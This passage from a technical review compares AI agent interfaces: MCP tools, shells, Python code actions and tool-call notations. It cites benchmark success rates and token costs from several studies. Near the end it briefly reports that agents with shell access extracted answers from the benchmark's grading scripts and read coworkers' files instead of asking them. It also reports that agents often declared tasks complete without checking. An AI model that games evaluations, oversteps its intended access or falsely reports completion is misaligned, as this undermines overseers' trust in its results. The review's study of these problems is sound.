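*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compared agents using GitHub's official MCP server, which has 44 tools, with agents using a shell and GitHub's command-line program, `gh`. The agents had to find an issue on GitHub, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and report how many files a folder contained. The study covered seven harnesses and five models, though not every combination. The researchers checked the repository afterwards instead of relying on the agents' reports.

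The title's claim is about token use. The median completed run used 14,660 input tokens in pi, a small harness, and 288,808 in qwen-code. The choice between MCP and the shell had no consistent effect. In 13 cases where the same harness and model completed the task both ways, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the shell run, with a median of 0.93. Repeating an identical run typically changed its token count by a factor of about 1.5, so nine of the 13 ratios are within ordinary variation.

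Runs failed equally often with MCP and the shell. In the five harnesses that supported MCP, three of 19 runs failed with each interface. In a set of repeated runs, four of 29 failed with each. These samples are too small to establish that the interfaces are equally reliable, since the 95% interval for the difference in the first set extends about 23 percentage points either way. The equality also depends on the smallest model, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Without it, three of 14 MCP runs and one of 14 shell runs failed in the first set.

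In an earlier version of Alier Forment and colleagues' experiment, agents with the MCP server could also reach GitHub by other routes. Only six of 21 runs used the MCP tools exclusively, and six completed the task entirely through the shell. Telling the agents which interface to use made no material difference, but removing the shell's credentials largely did. An agent with several interfaces can therefore recover from a broken tool by switching to another, and a researcher who doesn't check the calls may credit the recovery to the wrong interface. The study didn't count how often agents recovered from individual errors.

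The other observation comes from a mistake in the researchers' setup. One harness gave the MCP server the name of a credential instead of its value, so GitHub refused every call. The run looked like an ordinary partial failure, and only the agent's closing message identified the problem. Stopping to report a bad credential is the right recovery, but the automatic check scored it as an incomplete task. After the researchers fixed the setting, all three repeats succeeded.

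Shi and colleagues found that notation had large effects in a few cases, while Alier Forment and colleagues found no effect on the failure rate. These results are compatible because differences as large as Qwen3-14B's on ALFWorld were rare in the first study, and the second had too few runs to detect a moderate difference.

### Python as the action format

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, made an influential case for having agents act by writing Python, a method they named CodeAct. They argue that models have seen far more code than tool calls in training. Code can also pass one tool's result to another, or repeat a call in a loop, without a new query to the model each time. Python's libraries already produce detailed error messages, so developers don't have to write them for each tool.

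Researchers tested 17 models with actions written as code, JSON or plain text in a fixed format. The 82 tasks typically needed several tools, and models had up to ten turns per task. Twelve of the models had their highest success rate with code, counting ties. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 74.4% of tasks with code, 52.4% with JSON and 53.7% with plain text, and it needed about two fewer turns with code. Some models did better with JSON than with code, including Claude Instant (31.7% against 20.7%).

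The agents could react to errors between turns, so these scores include some recovery. But Wang and colleagues support their claim about error messages with an example conversation in which an agent corrects its own code, not with a recovery rate. Code's advantage could come entirely from needing fewer steps.

The comparison between JSON calls and code is less one-sided with newer models. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON calls with Python scripts on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, using 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the models, but code's average score was slightly lower, 77.0% against 78.6%, because three older models did much worse with it. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% with JSON to 55.0% with code, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini also lost about 20 points or more.

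All three wrote their scripts inside a shell command and put the two characters `\n` where a line break belonged, so Python reported a syntax error. The harness ended each attempt after the first script and scored it as zero. The 27-point drop for GPT-4o therefore measures format errors, not recovery.

GPT-5.6 Terra gained the most from code, scoring 84.1% with code and 73.5% with JSON. Its code score is close to GPT-4o's JSON score, so much of the gain reflects how poorly the newer model did with JSON on this test. The test also used dummy tools that returned their own arguments. In tasks where one result fed into the next call, the script had to calculate the intermediate value itself, which would often be impossible with real tools.

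The test did reveal one silent failure of JSON calls. When a task required many independent calls in one reply, Claude Sonnet 5 made all of them if there were no more than 70. Its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. A harness can't detect a missing call without information about how many the agent meant to make, so nothing prompts the agent to try again. A Python loop had no such limit, and GPT-5.6 Sol handled 100 JSON calls without difficulty.

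### Code that depends on results the agent hasn't seen

An agent that makes separate tool calls reads each result before it writes the next call, but an agent that writes a script has to predict what the results will look like. For example, if a tool returns a plain list of invoices and the script looks for a field named `invoices`, the script fails.

In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) compared ordinary MCP calls with scripts. Three open models worked on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools, covering areas such as billing, calendars and customer support. When using scripts, the models were limited to three per task. In one version of the script setup, each tool's description also stated the format of its result, such as the field names.

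| Model | MCP calls | Scripts, form of results stated | Scripts, form not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Two of the three models did worse with scripts than with MCP calls unless they were told what the tools would return. Without this information, a comparison could make code look like a poor action format when the problem is the tool descriptions. Qwen3.8-27B hardly needed the information, perhaps because it could inspect an unfamiliar result in its first script and use it correctly in the next.

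Rai decided on the main analysis before running the final tests, which makes the comparison of scripts with MCP calls more credible than most. But the 119 tasks come from only 21 templates, and Rai wrote the descriptions by hand for his own simulated world.

Code can fail more often than function calls and still lead to better results. In *GeoJSON Agents* (2025), a study of agents that analyse map data, an agent that wrote code reached 97.1% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for one that called predefined functions. Its code was more prone to errors because no schema checked the arguments, and it needed slightly more attempts per task (1.35 against 1.27 overall, and 1.67 against 1.50 on the hardest tasks).

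For strong coding agents, the choice between structured tools, a shell and code execution seems to affect cost more than success. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex three times each on 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 computation tasks. The agents had their usual tools, a shell but no edit tools, or a single tool for running code. Pass rates with the single tool were within 3 points of those with the cheapest alternative in every comparison. On the SWE-bench tasks, the single tool made Codex about 20% cheaper and Claude Code about 14% more expensive, though the increase could be chance. The increase was only 4% on tasks that Claude Code usually passed with every set of tools, so most of the extra cost came from harder tasks, where the agent spent more on attempts that often failed.

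### JSON, XML and plain text

A harness that uses structured calls also needs a notation for the model to write them in. Recent comparisons of notations measure how accurately models write calls or answers. None of the figures below measures how well an agent corrects a malformed call.

*Natural Language Tools* (2025) let models call tools in plain text instead of JSON, and average accuracy across ten models rose from 69.1% to 87.5%. Open models gained 26.1 points and closed models 10.6, which fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that companies had trained their closed models specifically to write JSON. The models in this test are at least a year old, so the gap may have narrowed since.

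A harness can ask for JSON in the prompt or enforce it through constrained decoding. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured these two effects separately on 200 school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON had little effect on accuracy or improved it. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Solving a problem inside a JSON answer differs from calling a tool, so the drops may differ in size for tool calls. But the results suggest that some models are more likely than others to make well-formed calls with wrong values, the risk described in the previous section.

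Some developers now train models on several notations at once. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model trained on nine combinations, with tool definitions in JSON, XML or Markdown and calls in JSON or one of two forms of XML. Its developers chose Markdown for the definitions because it used 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON on their data. Their early conversion program left out some details from the original definitions, such as arguments that can take more than one type. In one test, fixing this raised average accuracy over six combinations from 74.65% to 76.98% on single-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. A comparison of two notations can therefore mislead if the conversion loses information about the tools.

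## Whether interface design matters less for stronger models

Developers built windowed file viewers, linters and custom edit commands for models that often lost their place in a file or broke its syntax. Some now regard these tools as a temporary aid, arguing that strong models need only a plain shell because they write fewer malformed actions, can work out a mistake from a raw error message, and were trained with common tools.

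Even if these three claims are true, the conclusion could be false, because a shell is enough only if it also reports the failures that remain. When a command has the wrong effect but returns an ordinary success message, being good at writing commands and reading errors won't help the model notice the problem.

### The size of the gap in 2024

The usual starting point is SWE-agent's lead over a shell-only agent on SWE-bench Lite. When both agents had a demonstration, the lead was 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 13 points by the approximation used for SWE-agent's other results. The 10.7-point lead that Yang and colleagues highlight, which readers often take as the value of the interface, comes from a different comparison.

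The demonstration added 3.7 points for the shell agent and 1.7 for SWE-agent. The smaller gain for SWE-agent fits Yang and colleagues' view that simple commands reduce the need for examples, although both gains are within sampling error.

Yang and colleagues compared SWE-agent with the shell alone only for GPT-4 Turbo. They ran Claude 3 Opus with SWE-agent but not with the shell alone, so their results can't show how the gap between the two interfaces changes from one model to another.

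### Fewer malformed actions

Stronger models produce fewer malformed edits. Meng and colleagues' compile gate rejected far fewer patches from Claude Opus 5.5 than from GPT-4o. In Bölük's test, the weakest models gained the most from a better edit format.

Warp, which sells a coding agent, describes a similar change in *Warp scores 71% on SWE-bench Verified*. Its agent used to write edits as XML so the model wouldn't have to escape quotation marks and line breaks inside a structured call. As models improved, Warp found ordinary tool calls reliable enough.

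But Warp kept other kinds of help. Its harness retries failed calls automatically. If the text quoted in an edit doesn't match the file, the harness tries to match it without the indentation, then looks for the most similar passage. If it still can't apply the edit, it returns the reason to the agent. Common reasons were that the agent was wrong about which directory it was in or had repeated part of a path. Practice with the notation does not prevent these errors, because the calls are well-formed but contain wrong values.

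*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared structured tools with a shell on simulated office work, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a software company, 93.3% of structured calls and 92.1% of shell calls succeeded. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, the figures were 90.9% and 91.1%.

So even with these models, roughly one call in twelve failed. Not every failed call was malformed, since some shell commands report failure when a search finds nothing. But the structured tools, with their typed arguments, didn't make calls noticeably more reliable. The shell calls also did more at once, with a median of four commands per call on TheAgentCompany.

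### Recovery from raw errors

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had only a terminal and a file system. The agents operated business software by sending requests to its API, the interface it offers to other programs. On ServiceNow, an IT support platform, 97.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tool calls were `curl` commands, which send a web request and print the reply.

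In one run, an agent ordering an iPad hit errors caused by quotation marks in its JSON request and by API addresses that didn't exist. It wrote the request to a temporary file, tried other addresses and completed the order. Across the ServiceNow tasks, API and shell errors were about as common in successful runs as in failed ones. Bechard and colleagues infer that the agent generally recovered from individual errors, but this evidence is indirect because the comparison doesn't include what happened after each error.

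Mak and colleagues found that after a failed shell call on TheAgentCompany, agents with only a shell started their next shell call with the same command 76% of the time. Agents that also had structured tools did so 59% of the time, and a larger share of their shell calls failed (10.8% against 7.9%). These repeat rates don't measure recovery, because the next call may fail too, and an agent may sensibly inspect something else before trying again.

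Xu and Wu's experiment suggests that agents stop being able to use raw errors when the cause lies outside their own call, because the wording of the error made a large difference in those cases.

Advice that the agent couldn't follow hurt GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, far more than GPT-5.5. For some failures, accurate error messages may therefore matter more as models improve.

### Training on particular tools

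Familiar tools can work better than ones designed for the task. Bloop's *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps* describes a coding agent using Claude 4 Sonnet that did best when its developers removed their custom tools and kept two, which they say Anthropic had fine-tuned the model to use. One was bash, the standard Linux shell.

This is an argument for giving a model the tools it knows, which may not include a shell. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* compared a full set of tools with bash alone. Without the file tools, the smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, fell back on tool calls it had learned in training, which the harness could not run. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, 66% of its bash-only runs ended with such a call, and its average run lasted 15 turns, compared with 71 with the full set.

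Stronger models have habits too. GPT-4.1 favors OpenAI's own patch format, and Grok 4 had trouble with a similar one. Training on one format may make a model worse with others, but these results don't prove that, because the model may simply lack practice with them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test the same model on other formats before and after training it on the first.

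The best harness can also differ between models from the same company. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* cites a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 did best with OpenHands and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with SWE-agent. A developer who changes models may therefore need to retest the tools.

### Coding with only a shell

The best-known shell-only agent is mini-SWE-agent, from the group that built SWE-agent. The group writes in the README that it emphasised special interfaces in 2024, but that more capable models have made much of this unnecessary. The agent's central class is about 100 lines of Python, though the whole program is about 9,000 lines according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026).

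The team also wanted to keep differences between harnesses from affecting how models rank, so SWE-bench runs every model on its bash-only leaderboard in mini-SWE-agent. Willison reports that the benchmark's team reran the leaderboard with current models in February 2026, and he values these results because they don't come from the companies that make the models.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores on SWE-bench Verified. With mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 52.8% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 76.8%. OpenHands, a much larger harness, reached 77.6% with Opus 4.5, a lead of four tasks out of 500. Scores varied much more between harnesses with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranging from 33.6% to 53.6% across six harnesses.

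Faults in SWE-bench Verified weaken this narrowing as evidence. About 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, so good harnesses have little room to differ once scores are in the high seventies. A model that has memorized a fix from its training data also needs little help to find the right file or notice a bad edit. A high score with only a shell therefore can't show that a shell is enough for unfamiliar code, or how many errors the agent made while solving the tasks.

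No published study appears to have repeated SWE-agent's 2024 ablations on one of the strongest models of 2026. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* comes closest to showing how the value of special tools changes with model strength, because three of the four models it tests are different sizes of Nemotron-3.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified: all tools | Bash only | Terminal-Bench: all tools | Bash only |
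|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (128B) | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

Within the Nemotron family, the results fit the argument well. The smallest model needed the tools, while the largest did better without them and cost about half as much per task on SWE-bench Verified. With bash, it wrote larger changes and returned less often to files it had already edited (1.5 times per task instead of 4.6). The bash-only version also lacked the automatic linter and the read-before-edit rule. Because these checks were removed along with the tools, the result shows only that the benefits of using bash alone outweighed whatever the checks contributed, and the checks may still have helped.

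Mistral Medium 3.5 is the main counterexample. With all the tools, it did slightly better than the largest Nemotron model on SWE-bench Verified, but its score fell 23 points when it had only bash. It ended 32.8% of its bash-only runs without editing any file, compared with 1.2% of its runs with all the tools. A model that does well with one interface may therefore do badly with another. On Terminal-Bench, where Mistral already used bash for most of its actions, it scored higher with bash alone, though the difference is only six tasks in a single run.

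Other comparisons suggest that the choice of harness can matter more for a stronger model. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), which tested agents on scientific research tasks, MiniMax-M2.7 scored between 56.1% and 58.1% in every harness. Switching to Claude Opus 4.7 added 11.5 points with mini-SWE-agent but only 6.1 with Claude Code. The paper suggests that rigid harnesses limit strong models. If so, interface design still matters for strong models, and a simple interface suits them better.

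Extra structure has also helped in some cases. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a project that started with a bash-only agent and improved its harness automatically. In an ablation, the added tools raised the score by 3.3 points and long-term memory raised it by 5.6, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. Meng and colleagues' system with enforced checks also did much better on SWE-bench Lite than mini-SWE-agent did with the same model. The two systems differ in more than their checks, but mini-SWE-agent's bare shell clearly left room for improvement.

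### Office work with only a shell

Bechard and colleagues make the broadest case for giving agents a terminal. They tested four models on 729 tasks in ServiceNow, the software-development platform GitLab and the business-management system ERPNext. One agent used a terminal, another used ready-made MCP tools for each platform, and a third used a web browser. The terminal and browser agents had similar success rates, while the MCP agent did far worse. The terminal agent was also much cheaper than the browser agent.

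Many of the tasks were impossible with the MCP tools. The ServiceNow server had 83 tools but none for ordering from the catalogue or reading a dashboard chart, and gaps like these ruled out 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. So Bechard and colleagues also compared the agents on the 444 tasks whose type was feasible for all three agents.

| Model | MCP, all tasks | Terminal, all tasks | MCP, feasible tasks | Terminal, feasible tasks |
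|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | 72.7% | 51.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 78.7% | 60.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% | 73.5% | 59.9% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 77.5% | 56.8% | 78.3% |

Removing the impossible tasks cut the gap roughly in half. Much of the rest arose because the tools supported less than the API did. A tool for creating a record, for example, might accept only a few of the API's fields. Bechard and colleagues closed nearly all of the remaining gap by giving the agent a single structured tool that could send any API request.

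The advantage therefore came mainly from being able to send any request, which doesn't require a terminal. Bechard and colleagues also rule out better error recovery as the explanation. Their results are a strong argument against narrow tool catalogues, and they show that interface design still makes a large difference to strong models.

Mak and colleagues tested more directly whether structured tools add anything to a shell. Bash alone beat structured tools alone by 24.6 points on TheAgentCompany and 6.2 on APEX-Agents. Coverage may again explain part of the gap, since the tools didn't reach everything the shell could. Agents with both scored 0.6 and 0.2 points lower than agents with bash alone, and the 95% intervals exclude a benefit from adding the tools of more than about 2 points on either benchmark. This is good evidence that, for these two models and these kinds of work, ordinary structured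 tools add little to a shell.

Access to a shell also lets agents do things their developers don't want. Mak and colleagues found that agents with a shell sometimes extracted answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts or read the simulated coworkers' files instead of contacting them. They blocked both routes before the reported runs. They recommend a fixed set of tools where security rules require one, even though it lowers scores.

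Alier Forment and colleagues argue that a standard catalogue is also worth the effort when an agent can't know in advance which services it will encounter. An agent that repeats a known task can do without one.

### Failures that a shell does not report

One ServiceNow feature lets an administrator act as another user. In Bechard and colleagues' tests, the terminal agent found what looked like the right API address, sent a request and received HTTP status 200, which signals success. But the switch never took effect, because it depended on cookies in a browser session. None of the agents discovered this, and the terminal agent scored 0% on these tasks. The browser agent completed the switch in two clicks.

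Better models check results more often, and in Li's study checking almost always prevented duplicates after a lost reply. But checking can't prevent the duplicate when the network delivers one request twice. Preventing it requires an idempotency key in the original request, however capable the model is.

Interface changes also greatly improved strong models' results in the earlier tests with outdated text and wrong counts. Correcting the prompt or withholding doubtful numbers removed nearly all the wrong answers.

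These gains are much larger than SWE-agent's 7-point lead in 2024, but they don't show that interfaces matter more now, because the researchers built their benchmarks around hard-to-see failures, whereas SWE-bench measures ordinary repairs. How often silent failures occur in everyday work is largely unknown, though Mak and colleagues offer one indication. They had a language model classify the failed runs on TheAgentCompany, and the most common failure among agents with a shell was declaring a task complete without verifying it. Some of those agents may have missed a visible error, so the result doesn't show how many were misled by a false success message.
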